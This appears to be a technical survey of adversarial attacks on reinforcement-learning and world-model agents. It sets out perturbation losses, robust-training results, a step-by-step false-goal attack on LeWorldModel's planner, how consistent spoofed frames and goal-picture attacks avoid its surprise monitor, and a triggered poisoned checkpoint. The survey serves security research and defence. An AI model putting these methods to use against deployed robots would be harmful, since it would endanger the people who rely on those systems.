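In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022), Gross and colleagues state the target in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about sequences of events, such as "the robot reaches the charger before its battery runs out". Model checking then calculates the exact probability that the claim holds by working through every state the system can reach. They measure an attack by how much it changes that probability and choose attacks on that basis. The target is more precise than a learned preference, but the method needs a model of the environment small enough to check exhaustively. That rules out most robots with continuous movements unless someone first simplifies the model.

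An attacker can also alter the commands sent to the motors instead of the observations. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a network to add a perturbation to each command so that a robot drove to the attacker's goal instead of its own. The attacker needs a working copy of the victim and its environment, but not the victim's weights. The victim still observes its true position, so it can counteract the attack by correcting its course at the next step.

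In the tests, a new pair of goals appeared whenever the robot reached either one. With the two goals at least one unit apart, a simple point robot reached the attacker's goal 11.3 times per episode and its own 0.5 times. The attacker had far less control over a car with more complex dynamics, which reached the attacker's goal 5.2 times and its own 4.5 times. In both cases, the attacker received only the motor commands and the distance to its own goal. Adding the robot's sensor readings made the attack weaker on both robots, apparently because fewer training runs converged.

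*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) describes an attack in which the attacker supplies demonstrations of the desired behaviour. The attacker then uses imitation learning to train a policy that perturbs the victim's observations so that the victim reproduces that behaviour. The attack works with limited access to the victim's policy, whereas earlier attacks of this type generally needed its weights.

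### Whether robust training carries over

Adversarial training exposes an agent to attacks while it learns. Most versions use an attacker that minimises reward, so protection against a targeted attacker depends partly on how much the target behaviour would reduce the agent's reward. If no attacker within the budget can push an agent's average return below 3,000, a targeted attacker within the same budget can't make it adopt a behaviour that averages 1,000. The agent could still be vulnerable to a detour that leaves its return at 4,000.

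Adversarial training doesn't guarantee a minimum return under attack. On the Ant task, Sun, Zheng and colleagues tested an agent trained against SA-RL. Its average return was 3,765 under SA-RL but only 220 under PA-AD, although both attacks minimise reward. Training against PA-AD gave broader protection, with an average return of 2,986 under PA-AD and 3,694 under SA-RL. An agent may therefore withstand one attack because that attack is weak, and still fail against a stronger one with the same goal.

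Bai and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on targeted attacks. They alternated between training an agent and training a RAT attacker, and compared the resulting agent with agents trained by methods built around SA-RL and PA-AD. A fourth method, RAT-WocaR, uses no attacker during training. It estimates how much reward the intention policy could collect and minimises that amount. The table shows each trained agent's average return on the original task under RAT attack.

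| Task | Trained against SA-RL | Trained against PA-AD | Trained against RAT | RAT-WocaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Lock | 469 | 491 | 874 | 774 |
| Door Unlock | 393 | 398 | 477 | 525 |
| Faucet Open | 610 | 438 | 442 | 1,223 |
| Faucet Close | 1,362 | 661 | 1,048 | 1,369 |

On the door tasks, training against RAT gave better protection than training against either of the other attackers. On the faucet tasks, the agent trained against SA-RL kept a higher return under RAT than the agent trained against RAT. Training against one attacker may therefore give some protection against another, but the pattern is inconsistent and several averages have large standard deviations. On Door Lock, for example, the average of 874 has a standard deviation of 444. Return is also an indirect measure. Bai and colleagues do not show how often RAT still induced the target behaviour or what these agents earned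 without an attack, so a low return could partly reflect an agent that had learned the task poorly.

Another approach is to make the agent's actions less sensitive to small changes in what it observes, which should help regardless of the attacker's goal. But a robot has to respond to small changes to do its job. Yamabe and colleagues prove that sensitivity early in an episode matters most for defence against behaviour-targeted attacks, because early mistakes can affect more of the episode. They therefore penalise sensitivity during training, with a weight that shrinks over the episode, and describe this as the first defence designed specifically for such attacks.

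A summary on Papernotes reports that this defence stayed robust while performing 28.2% better on the original task than SA-PPO, an older method that also penalises sensitivity. The gain is in ordinary performance, so SA-PPO may already have given similar protection while doing worse on the task. In Sun, Zheng and colleagues' tests on Ant, however, PA-AD, a strong reward-minimising attack, cut the SA-PPO agent's return from 4,292 to −1,296.

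Newer attacks still get past these defences. He et al. lowered the performance of agents protected by adversarial training or by a penalty on sensitivity. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) freezes a trained defender and trains a new attacker against it, which is a harder test than reusing attacks built for other agents. Rewarding that attacker for inducing a chosen behaviour, and counting how often the behaviour occurs, would directly test whether the protection extends to targeted attacks.

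## Dreamer and TD-MPC2 agents: which generic loss does most damage

The strongest attacks on simulated robots used a second network trained to steer the victim. To lower the return without training another network, an attacker needs a loss with a usable gradient on the current frame. For an ordinary policy, action error is the obvious candidate. A world-model agent also has a latent state, a critic and a network that predicts the next latent state, and the attacker can target any of these.

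Zhang and colleagues compared five such losses in their benchmark, ARB4WM. All five are untargeted.

### Five losses

The attacked agents were the original Dreamer and three variants, R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro. All four work the same way at run time and differ mainly in how training shapes the latent state. For example, the original learns to reconstruct the camera image, while R2-Dreamer's training penalises latent features that duplicate one another.

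Each agent learned ten Meta-World robot-arm tasks and ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC), which covers balancing, walking and reaching. Without an attack, the agents succeeded in 97% to 100% of Meta-World episodes and averaged between 859 and 943 out of a possible 1,000 on DMC.

At every frame, a Dreamer agent makes two estimates of z, the random part of its latent state. The prior p(z) uses only the previous latent state and action, while the posterior q(z) also uses the new frame. The agent joins z to its recurrent memory h, and both the actor and the critic V take the combined vector f as input. The actor outputs a mean and a spread for each motor command.

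| Loss | Quantity the attacker maximises | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Policy divergence | KL(π_clean ‖ π_adv) | Move the action distribution away from the one for the clean frame |
| Policy entropy | H(π_adv) | Widen the action distribution |
| Value suppression | −V(f_adv) | Lower the critic's estimate of future return |
| Latent drift | ‖z_adv − z_clean‖² + ‖h_adv − h_clean‖² | Move the latent state and memory away from their clean values |
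| Dynamics consistency | KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) | Widen the gap between the estimates made with and without the new frame |

The first three losses would work on any agent with an actor and a critic, whereas latent drift and dynamics consistency need a world model. Raising policy entropy directly affects behavior only if the agent samples its actions, because a wider spread then makes its movements more erratic. If the agent always takes the mean action, the perturbation does harm only when it also shifts the mean.

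### Scoring an attack across budgets

An attack that looks weak at one budget may be strong at another. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured each agent's score R at several budgets, ε₀ = 0 up to ε_K, and computed the area under the resulting curve:

nAUC = Σ ½(Rₖ + Rₖ₊₁)(εₖ₊₁ − εₖ) / (ε_K · C)

where C is 1,000 for DMC and 1 for Meta-World. Suppose an agent scores 900 without an attack, 300 at ε = 0.04 and 100 at ε = 0.08. The two slices of area are 24 and 8, and dividing their sum by 0.08 × 1,000 gives an nAUC of 0.40. A lower figure means a stronger attack.

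The "n" stands for normalised, but C is the same for every agent. An attack with no effect would leave R2-Dreamer at about 0.93 on DMC and Dreamer-Pro at 0.86, because Dreamer-Pro is worse at the tasks. The score is therefore better for comparing losses on one agent than for comparing agents.

The benchmark averages results from a single gradient step and from ten-step PGD, which may put the policy divergence and latent drift losses at a disadvantage. Its published algorithm starts each attack at the clean image, where both losses are at their minimum of zero and so have zero gradient. A gradient attack then has no initial direction unless the random sampling of the latent state supplies one. Both losses did a lot of damage, so something evidently supplied a direction, but a random start, as in standard PGD, would have made the comparison fairer.

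### Value suppression and policy entropy win most often

Value suppression had the lowest nAUC in 32 of the 80 agent-task pairs (four agents on 20 tasks), policy entropy in 28, and policy divergence in 12. Latent drift and dynamics consistency each had the lowest nAUC in four.

The table shows the average nAUC for two of the agents, with random noise as the control. The averages show how close the losses were in the damage they did, which a count of how often each loss did the most damage does not.

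| Agent and tasks | Random noise | Policy divergence | Policy entropy | Value suppression | Latent drift | Dynamics consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer, Meta-World | 0.873 | 0.587 | 0.468 | 0.497 | 0.597 | 0.651 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE, Meta-World | 0.930 | 0.519 | 0.436 | 0.427 | 0.571 | 0.656 |
| R2-Dreamer, DMC | 0.819 | 0.351 | 0.381 | 0.350 | 0.391 | 0.421 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE, DMC | 0.763 | 0.319 | 0.304 | 0.313 | 0.354 | 0.382 |

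On DMC, the choice of loss hardly mattered. Value suppression and policy divergence differed by 0.001 on R2-Dreamer, and latent drift did 91% as much damage as value suppression, with the noise result as the baseline. The gaps were wider on Meta-World, where latent drift did only 73% as much damage to R2-Dreamer. Latent drift is thus fairly strong but seldom the most damaging loss.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks on value estimates, latent states and dynamics can be as damaging as attacks on the policy. The averages support this for value estimates. For latent states and dynamics, it is nearly true on DMC, but on Meta-World attacks on policy entropy did clearly more damage than attacks on either.

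When Zhang and colleagues built perturbations on one agent and applied them to another, value suppression and policy entropy also transferred best, and dynamics consistency transferred worst. They tested this on a single reaching task. Simple image filters such as JPEG compression recovered part of the lost score, but they recovered less when the attacker accounted for the filter.

The ranking also depends on the optimiser. Against DreamerV3 on Atari, Guo and colleagues' automated search most often selected APGD-CE, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On DMC it most often selected FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision. A benchmark with fixed settings, such as ten steps of ε/10, may rank losses partly by how well those settings suit them.

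The same search shows that how often an attack changes the agent's action is only loosely related to how much harm it does. On DMC, the search nearly doubled the normalised drop in reward compared with randomly chosen settings, from 0.352 to 0.682, but the rate at which the attack changed the agent's action rose only from 0.721 to 0.800. Since the attack changed few additional actions, most of the extra damage must have come from changes that were larger or worse timed.

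Neither benchmark measured a specified unsafe outcome. A low walking score could mean that the robot fell or that it barely moved, and a failed Meta-World episode could mean that the arm collided violently with something or that it never reached the object. The results rank the losses by how much they reduce performance, so they don't show which loss would work best for causing a particular accident.

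### Why lowering the critic's estimate changes the action

A Dreamer actor chooses actions without using the critic, so the success of value suppression needs explaining. Zhang and colleagues point out that Dreamer agents use value estimates to judge imagined futures and to train the actor. But both uses occur during training, and the attack begins afterward, when the actor's weights are fixed.

The layout of the agent offers a better explanation, which Zhang and colleagues set out when they compare the four variants. Each frame passes through three stages:

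eₜ = E(oₜ), sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, eₜ), uₜ = H(sₜ)

where E encodes the image, F updates the latent state, and H is either the actor or the critic. An attacker who can alter only the image has just one way to lower the critic's output, which is to change sₜ. The actor reads the same sₜ.

For a small change Δs, the critic's estimate changes by g · Δs, where g is the critic's gradient, and the action changes by J_A Δs, where J_A contains the actor's sensitivity to each latent feature. The action stays the same only if Δs lies in directions that don't affect the actor's output. That is unlikely, because training adjusts the actor to reach states with high critic estimates, so both networks tend to rely on the same features.

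Value suppression may also push the latent state in a more harmful direction than latent drift does. In a walking task, the critic should assign low values to states in which the robot is falling. If the attack makes an upright robot's latent state resemble a falling one, the actor may respond with a recovery movement that topples it. The loss would then work somewhat like a targeted attack, with low-value states as the target, whereas latent drift scores all displacements of the same length equally. This explanation follows from the architecture, but nobody has yet tested it by checking what the altered latent states resemble.

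One small experiment confirms that value suppression affects the actor. Zhang and colleagues covered parts of an image from the reaching task and measured how much the actor's mean action changed. The target accounted for 3.4% of this sensitivity on the clean image and 2.2% under value suppression, about the same as under the two losses that attack the policy directly. The test used a single frame, so it shows that the effect exists but is weak evidence of its usual size.

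Qiaoben and colleagues' critic-based attack, which used the critic to pick an action for the victim, was weak on MuJoCo robots. Value suppression instead changes the apparent state and leaves the actor to choose a response. This difference could explain why value suppression worked and the other attack failed.

### When to attack an agent with memory

Zhang and colleagues also varied which frames the attacker could alter, on four DMC tasks with budgets up to ε = 0.12. These are the nAUC scores for R2-Dreamer:

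| Frames attacked | Random noise | Policy divergence | Policy entropy | Value suppression | Latent drift | Dynamics consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.912 | 0.487 | 0.500 | 0.442 | 0.540 | 0.607 |
| First half | 0.935 | 0.692 | 0.707 | 0.678 | 0.720 | 0.763 |
| Second half | 0.936 | 0.749 | 0.820 | 0.737 | 0.776 | 0.826 |
| Every second | 0.922 | 0.719 | 0.738 | 0.678 | 0.762 | 0.804 |
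| Every fourth | 0.954 | 0.933 | 0.936 | 0.890 | 0.953 | 0.959 |
| Every sixth | 0.962 | 0.950 | 0.949 | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.964 |

Attacking the first half did more damage than attacking the second with every loss, but most of the harm seems to occur while the attack is running. Measured relative to the noise results, the first-half attack did 55% to 58% as much damage as attacking every frame, and 60% to 63% on Dreamer-InfoNCE. The figure would be 50% if nothing carried over and both halves mattered equally, and much closer to 100% if the agent never recovered.

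Spacing out the attacked frames weakened the attack more than proportionally. Value suppression kept about half its full effect when applied to every second frame, but only 14% when applied to every fourth frame. At that spacing, the other losses did even less damage to R2-Dreamer, and dynamics consistency did no more damage than noise.

A first-order calculation by Zhang and colleagues fits this pattern. The change in the agent's output at time t is roughly a sum over all earlier perturbations,

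Δuₜ ≈ Σₖ J_H (Aₜ Aₜ₋₁ ⋯ Aₖ₊₁) Bₖ J_E δₖ

where δₖ is the perturbation to frame k. J_E and Bₖ carry it into the latent state, each A passes it on by one time step, and J_H converts it into a change of output. If each A halves the disturbance, a perturbation from four frames ago has a sixteenth of its original effect. Attacking every frame keeps adding new terms before the old ones fade, whereas clean frames in between give the latent state time to recover.

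Lin and colleagues' attack on Atari agents needed only a quarter of the frames, but it was timed to selected moments, whereas ARB4WM attacks on a fixed schedule regardless of what is happening in the task. A well-timed attack on a quarter of the frames might therefore do far more damage to a Dreamer agent than the table suggests.

An attacker can also design the loss to account for the agent's memory. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Attacks Against World Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), presents an attack whose loss spans several frames, so that a perturbation to one frame influences later decisions. The paper pairs it with a latent-space attack that needs access only to the agent's perception module. Needing less access is a practical reason to choose a latent loss, even if value suppression would do more damage.

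### TRAP: lowering the scores that decide a plan

TD-MPC2 uses value estimates when it acts. At each step it simulates short action sequences, scores them by predicted reward and value, and carries out the start of the best one. An attacker can therefore interfere with the scores.

In *TRAP*, Duan, Zhang and Luo (2026) argue that only a few high-scoring futures influence the decision, so an attack should concentrate on those. They call TRAP a backdoor attack, but it does not change the trained model. The attacker optimises one fixed patch beforehand on recordings from a few episodes, then places it on every frame. The patch replaces the pixels beneath it, and the default ε = 64 limits the patch's own values. It can be plainly visible, unlike a faint change spread across the image.

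A straightforward loss for this patch would be the total predicted reward and value,

minimise E[Σₖ γᵏ (r(ẑₜ₊ₖ) + αV(ẑₜ₊ₖ))]

which extends value suppression to the imagined future. Duan and colleagues consider this insufficient because the planner depends on how futures compare, and their own loss works as follows.

1. Imagine a batch of futures from the same recorded frame, with and without the patch. Let ΔJ_{b,k} be the change in the score of future b at step k.
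2. In each future, select the steps with the highest clean scores and average ΔJ over them to get S_b.
3. Combine the S_b values with a softmin, a smooth version of the minimum, and adjust the patch to lower the result.

Two penalties, which Duan and colleagues call gates, stabilise the optimisation. The sign gate adds (ΔJ)² wherever the patch has raised a score. The magnitude gate adds (ΔJ + β)² wherever a score has fallen by more than a margin β. Two other terms keep the patch smooth and limit its overall strength.

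This loss doesn't match the idea behind it, which was to select the best futures. It selects the best steps within every future and never compares one future with another. If the patch lowered all scores by five points, the loss would improve while the planner's choice stayed the same. The softmin is also puzzling, because by its usual definition it gives most weight to the futures that the patch has already suppressed most, yet Duan and colleagues say it favours those that are hard to suppress. In practice, the patch did reorder many of the imagined futures, even though the loss does not require this.

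The table shows the average percentage drop in return. Drops above 100% are possible in Pong, where the score can become negative.

| Agent | Task | Random patch | TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Crafter | −0.1 | 63.2 |
| DreamerV3 | Cheetah run | −0.4 | 22.8 |
| DreamerV3 | Dog run | −0.3 | 9.8 |
| DreamerV3 | Humanoid walk | 3.1 | 69.8 |
| DreamerV3 | Walker walk | −0.2 | 18.5 |
| DreamerV3 | Seaquest | 97.2 | 97.5 |
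| DreamerV3 | Pong | 151.8 | 164.5 |
| DreamerV3 | Breakout | 97.1 | 98.8 |
| DreamerV3 | Space Invaders | 90.4 | 93.3 |
| TD-MPC2 | Hopper hop | 51.2 | 99.8 |
| TD-MPC2 | Cheetah run | 9.3 | 98.4 |
| TD-MPC2 | Walker walk | 1.9 | 92.4 |

On the two tasks that both agents attempted, TRAP removed more than 90% of TD-MPC2's return but only about a fifth of DreamerV3's. This difference would be expected if the attack works through the scores, because DreamerV3 does not rank imagined futures at run time and the patch can influence its actor only through the shared latent state. But the agents differ in many other ways, so the comparison is at most weak evidence for this explanation. The Atari results are almost no help in judging the loss, because a random patch ruined play there too.

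Duan and colleagues also claim that the effects of attacks on latent states or one-step outputs fade during planning. Their main table compares TRAP only with a random patch. TRAP's better result shows that optimising the patch helps, but not that its loss is better than latent drift, policy divergence or the plain sum of rewards and values. ARB4WM gives some reason to doubt the claim, because one-step policy losses and latent drift badly damaged Dreamer agents, although those attacks altered the whole image afresh at every frame. Duan and colleagues' own measurements are also evidence against it, because the distance between the clean and patched latent states grew over the first few imagined steps and then stayed large.

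The ablations, run at ε = 32, do not establish whether the attack works because it targets high scores. The full method lowered the return by 41.4%. The drop was 35.1% without the magnitude gate, 32.2% without the sign gate and 31.3% without both, so the gates strengthen an attack that already works. Removing the tail loss almost eliminated the effect, which Duan and colleagues take as evidence that targeting the high scores is what matters. But the remaining terms only penalise score increases, excessive decreases and conspicuous patches. Since none of them rewards damage, the attack would have collapsed without the tail loss whether or not targeting high scores matters. Replacing the tail with an average over all imagined steps would have tested this.

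### Attacking the imagined video itself

Some world models generate video for a person to explore, with no agent or reward. The user supplies a starting image and a series of camera movements or game controls, and the model produces the frames that follow. *BadWorld* (Shen, Cui and Yang, 2026) attacked two such models by perturbing the starting image.

These models turn random noise into video in steps. At each step, a network predicts a velocity v, the direction and speed of the change. Velocity-Min minimises ‖v‖², which leaves noise in the picture, and Velocity-Max maximises ‖v‖². The other two losses use v_ref, the velocity that would produce a motionless copy of the starting image. Drift-Min minimises ‖v − v_ref‖² and Drift-Max maximises it.

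Velocity-Min was the strongest loss on Astra, a model with camera controls. It lowered a standard measure of image quality from 0.690 to 0.513, compared with 0.564 for Drift-Max and 0.680 for random noise. Several losses worked on Matrix-Game-2.0, which uses game controls. Drift-Max beat Velocity-Min there on four of seven measures, including image quality, which fell from 0.648 to 0.364 with Drift-Max and to 0.442 with Velocity-Min. Shen and colleagues still call Velocity-Min the strongest on this model too.

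How bad an attack looks to a viewer might not match how much it harms a planner. On Matrix-Game-2.0, Drift-Min produced nearly motionless video, but image quality fell only to 0.623, and to a viewer it is the mildest of the four attacks. If a planner used that video to predict whether a car would move into its path, a clear, stationary picture could mislead it more than a visibly broken one.

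## LeWorldModel: making a planner pursue a false goal

LeWorldModel learns from recordings without rewards and has no reward or value scores like those TRAP attacks in TD-MPC2. The goal picture alone specifies its task, so an attacker who changes how the model encodes that picture can give the planner a different task.

### Two images decide the plan

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder and the predictor together. The main loss is the error in predicting the next latent state. A second loss keeps the latent states spread out in a roughly Gaussian distribution. Without it, the encoder could make prediction trivial by mapping every image to the same point.

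In the Push-T task, a round agent pushes a T-shaped block to a given position and angle. The planner uses the current camera frame and a picture of the goal to search for a sequence of 25 actions. After all 25 are carried out, it searches again using a new frame. The episode ends after 50 actions, so its outcome depends on only two searches.

A false block position can mislead this search only if the block strongly affects latent distance. Bhosikar and colleagues checked this by re-rendering 4,000 scenes with one detail changed. Moving the block one pixel shifted the latent state by 0.82 on average, three times as much as moving the agent the same distance did.

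This seems to conflict with *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which found only a weak correlation (0.13) between latent distance and physical distance on Push-T. Bhosikar and colleagues reproduce the weak correlation and attribute it to saturation. Latent distance grows quickly as the block moves, reaching 88% of the typical distance between unrelated scenes after 32 pixels. Among the closest 5% of scene pairs, the correlation rises to 0.41. The block's position therefore matters most when the planner makes its final adjustments near the goal.

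### The attack, step by step

The main version of the attack alters only the goal picture, once, before the episode starts.

1. Render a copy of the goal scene in which only the block has moved, by about 17 pixels. The task allows an error of about 9 pixels, so the false goal is two tolerances away from the true one.
2. Encode this scene with the public encoder to get z_target.
3. Use PGD to find an image within ε of the real goal picture whose encoding is as close as possible to z_target.
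4. Give the planner that image in place of the real goal picture.

To a person, the altered goal picture still shows the block in the right place, but the planner receives a goal vector that corresponds to a different position. The unmodified search then looks for actions that move the block to that position. In a second version, the attacker leaves the goal picture alone and perturbs the camera frame before each search, so that the planner gets the block's current position wrong.

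Bhosikar and colleagues tested whether the attacked encoding represents a moved block, since a low attack loss doesn't prove that it does. They trained a separate network on clean images to read the objects' positions from the latent state, and did not use it in the attack. This network placed the block closer to the false position than the true one in 73% of scenes at ε = 4/255 and in 98% at 8/255. The agent's decoded position changed by about 6 pixels. When the block was moved 35 pixels instead, the rate at 4/255 was 24%, so larger displacements are harder to imitate.

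### Planning success on Push-T

The planner succeeded in 87.0% of 300 episodes without an attack. The table gives its success rate on the same episodes under each attack. A "perfect" false image is an unperturbed rendering of the false scene. Testing with it shows how much damage an exact imitation would do.

| Image altered | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | Perfect false image | Random noise, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
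| Goal picture | 32.3% | 21.3% | 18.3% | 87.7% |
| Camera frames | 35.3% | 25.3% | 27.0% | 88.3% |

At 4/255, the attack on the goal picture caused about 80% of the loss that a perfect false goal would cause. Random noise twice that size did no harm, so noise within the attacker's budget does not explain these results. Stronger noise can hurt LeWorldModel, and *Flow-JEPA* (2026) presents a variant designed to withstand it better.

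The noise control cannot show that the attacker needs a false goal, because the noise hardly changed the latent state. Random noise moved the encoding by at most 0.42, whereas imitating a moved block requires a shift of 7 to 18. A better test would use a perturbation that moves the encoding as far as the imitation does, but in a different direction.

### Failure and directed failure

An episode fails if the block misses the true goal. The failure is directed if the block ends up where the attacker wanted it.

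Bhosikar and colleagues measure direction by counting the episodes in which the block finishes nearer the false goal than the true one. The false goals are far enough away that these episodes are practically all failures, so dividing by the failure rate gives the share of failures that went the attacker's way. These are the results for the attack on the goal picture at 8/255:

| False goal | Task failed | Block ended nearer the false goal | Share of failures |
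|---|---|---|---|
| Block moved 17 pixels | 78.7% | 65% | 83% |
| Block moved 35 pixels | 92.3% | 64% | 69% |
| Block rotated by 45° | 74.7% | 47% | 63% |

Checking whether the block ended nearer the false goal is a lenient test. A block pushed in a random direction could easily pass it about half the time, so the 63% for the rotated block is weak evidence that the attack controlled the planner. The result for the 17-pixel shift is more convincing. At 1/255, where the planner still succeeded in 79.0% of episodes, the block ended nearer the false goal in only 6%. The rise from 6% to 65% would be hard to explain if the attack only made the planner less accurate.

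Bhosikar and colleagues used one batch of 50 episodes at 4/255 to choose an illustration, and that batch allows a stricter count. The attacked planner failed in 35 episodes (70%). In 15 of those (30% of the batch), the clean planner had succeeded and the attacked block finished within the task's own position tolerance of the false goal.

The 35-pixel target shows the same gap. At 4/255, the attack imitated this target less well than the 17-pixel one and rarely moved the encoded block closer to this target than to its true position, yet planning success fell further, to 25.0%. A partial shift probably explains this. Moving the encoded block by 10 pixels makes the planner miss a goal with a 9-pixel tolerance, even though the block has moved less than a third of the way to the attacker's target.

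### Why Cube loses less

Bhosikar and colleagues also attacked the goal picture in LeWorldModel's other three tasks. In Two-Room, an agent travels between rooms; in Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves to a given pose; and in Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. The second column shows the fraction by which the attack reduced the squared latent distance to the false goal.

| Task | Distance closed at 8/255 | Success, no attack | Success at 8/255 | Success, perfect false goal | Goal already met at start |
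|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97% | 87.0% | 21.3% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| Two-Room | 86% | 86.0% | 30.0% | 38.4% | 8.4% |
| Reacher | 82% | 61.2% | 26.0% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Cube | 97% | 70.0% | 53.2% | 55.6% | 73.2% |

The attack imitated the false goal as closely in Cube as in Push-T, but it lowered the planner's success rate in Cube by only 17 points. In nearly three quarters of the Cube episodes, the cube starts within 4 cm of its goal, which already counts as success. To cause a failure in those episodes, the attacker has to make the robot move the cube away, but the robot moves cubes unreliably. The clean planner succeeded in only 38.8% of the episodes that required a move.

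Among those harder episodes, the attack lowered success to 28.4%, but with only 67 episodes the drop could be chance. In the episodes that began at the goal, success fell from 81.4% to 62.3%. In both groups, a perfect false goal did about as little damage as the imitation, so a better imitation would not have helped the attacker. The attack was limited by how well the planner could carry out the false task.

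In Two-Room, success was lower under the attack than with a perfect false goal. Some of this difference may be due to chance. The attack never matched the target encoding exactly, so the perturbation may also have done damage beyond imitating the false scene.

### When the false scene is off-manifold

The method requires a false scene that differs from the real one only in the chosen object. On Reacher, Bhosikar and colleagues found that their own renderer drew the floor's checkerboard slightly out of place compared with the training images. This floor difference put the encodings of two pictures of the same arm pose 223 squared units apart, more than the 193 produced by moving the arm 0.4 radians.

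Such an image is off-manifold because the model never saw that floor in training. When Bhosikar and colleagues replaced the goal image with a re-rendered image of the arm in exactly the right pose, the success rate fell from 56.0% to 27.3%. A researcher who used these renderings as false goals would blame the false arm pose for failures that the floor caused.

The mismatch can also make an attack look weaker than it is. When both the starting image and the target came from the faulty renderer, PGD at 8/255 closed 60% of the latent distance between them, compared with 82% for real frames. For the final Reacher results, Bhosikar and colleagues therefore took each target from a real frame that showed the arm in a different pose during the same episode.

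### What an untargeted attack would do

Bhosikar and colleagues also ran an untargeted version of the attack, which maximises the distance between the clean and perturbed encodings, like the latent drift loss used against Dreamer agents. At 1/255, it moved the encoding by 6.4, about fifteen times as far as noise did at 8/255. The separate position-reading network showed that the attack corrupted the agent's encoded position instead of moving only the block. They report no planning success rate for this attack in the main results or the appendices, so their experiments show that a false goal works, but not that it works better than an untargeted attack with the same budget.

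The planner's cost function explains why a large displacement might achieve little. Let x₁ and x₂ be the predicted end states of two plans, and suppose the attack moves the goal vector from g to g′. Since the cost is a squared distance, the gap between the two plans' costs changes by

−2(x₁ − x₂) · (g′ − g)

Only the part of the goal's shift that lies along the difference between the plans' end states can change which plan the planner chooses. Suppose the latent space has two dimensions, the goal is at (1, 0), and two plans end at (0.9, 0) and (0.2, 0). Moving the goal to (1, 10) adds 100 to both costs, so the planner still chooses the first plan. Moving it to (0.1, 0), less than a tenth as far, makes the planner choose the second. A rendered false scene gives the attacker a useful shift because it moves the goal towards a state that plans can reach.

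For perturbed camera frames, An, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, prove a related result. If the perturbation moves a plan's predicted end state from x to x̃, the plan's cost changes by at most

b = ‖x − x̃‖ (‖x − g‖ + ‖x̃ − g‖)

If the gap between the best plan and another plan is larger than the sum of their b values, the perturbation cannot reverse their order. The predictor may also shrink or amplify the initial shift as it rolls the plan forward, so the distance between two encodings doesn't show how far apart the predicted outcomes will be.

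An untargeted attack could still be effective. The misplaced floor on Reacher is accidental evidence of this, because that shift contained no false arm pose and still halved the success rate. In a space with 192 dimensions, a large shift will usually have some component that matters to the planner. It is not yet known whether untargeted PGD would lower Push-T success as much as the false goal did, but this would be simple to test.

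### The surprise monitor

LeWorldModel has a possible warning signal, which Maes and colleagues call surprise. It measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the frame that arrived. In their tests, surprise rose sharply when an object teleported, but an abrupt change of colour had no significant effect.

Bhosikar and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of clean clips would trigger the alarm. At 4/255, a single spoofed camera frame in an otherwise clean clip raised surprise 70-fold and always set off the alarm, because the block seemed to jump. When the attacker spoofed every frame with the same false offset, surprise rose only 5.4-fold and the alarm went off in 57% of clips, because a block that is always 17 pixels out of place still moves almost normally.

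The attack on the goal picture avoids the monitor completely because the predictor never forecasts the goal, so there is no prediction to compare it with. Bhosikar and colleagues suggest checking the goal's encoding against the first camera frame, but they did not test this. An untargeted attack on the camera might be easier to catch than a consistent false offset, because its loss does not keep successive latent states compatible, but they did not report surprise values for that attack either.

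### Poisoned checkpoints: steering needs the planner's cost

*When the World Lies* distinguishes even more clearly between making a planner fail and steering its behavior. The attacker trains a LeWorldModel checkpoint to behave normally until a trigger, such as a red patch, appears in the camera image. The trigger is meant to make the planner take one action the attacker has chosen, whatever goal the user has set.

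One part of the training loss makes the encoder map every image with the patch to the same latent state. This alone doesn't determine the action, because the planner still searches from that state towards the user's goal. The attacker therefore adds a loss computed on an imitation of the planner's search. The real search keeps only the best-scoring plans, and gradients can't pass through that selection. The imitation keeps every plan but gives better-scoring ones more weight, so the attacker can train the model until the weighted average plan matches the chosen action.

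On Reacher, the full attack brought 95% of triggered actions close to the attacker's direction, and the arm completed its task in 10.6% of triggered episodes. Without the loss aimed at the planner, no actions came close to that direction, yet task success was lower, at 4%. Judged by success rate alone, the version without this loss would look like the stronger attack, although it gave the attacker no control over the robot.

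Retraining the poisoned checkpoint on clean data to repair it reduced the share of steered actions from 95% to 39%, but the arm still succeeded in only 8% of triggered episodes. The trigger patch itself accounts for part of the failure, since it lowered an unpoisoned model's success from 81% to 52% without steering it.

The attacker in Bhosikar and colleagues' work wants to reach a particular end state. The planner already searches for actions that reach a given state, so they did not need a loss aimed at the planner. No goal image corresponds to a fixed action that ignores the goal, so an attacker who wants to force one has to reshape the costs.

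### Adversarial plans without an attacker

A planner can also exploit errors in its own world model. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* calls a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails to when carried out. A plan can have a low predicted cost only because the model has made an error, and a longer search has more chances to find such errors.

On a navigation task called Wall, a planner using the world model DINO-WM solved 56% of problems after 11 rounds of search but only 39% after 30, although the predicted cost kept falling. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* measures how often the planner solves a problem in some round but fails with its final plan. For LeWorldModel, the rate was 47% on Reacher, 16% on Cube, 8% on Push-T and 7% on Two-Room. These figures are for a single search, and replanning can recover some of the losses.

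Nobody chose these failures, so they have no intended direction. They still affect how to read attack results, because a planner that already fails on its own leaves an attacker fewer successful runs to disrupt. Bhosikar and colleagues compared attacked and clean runs on the same episodes, which avoids attributing those failures to the attack.

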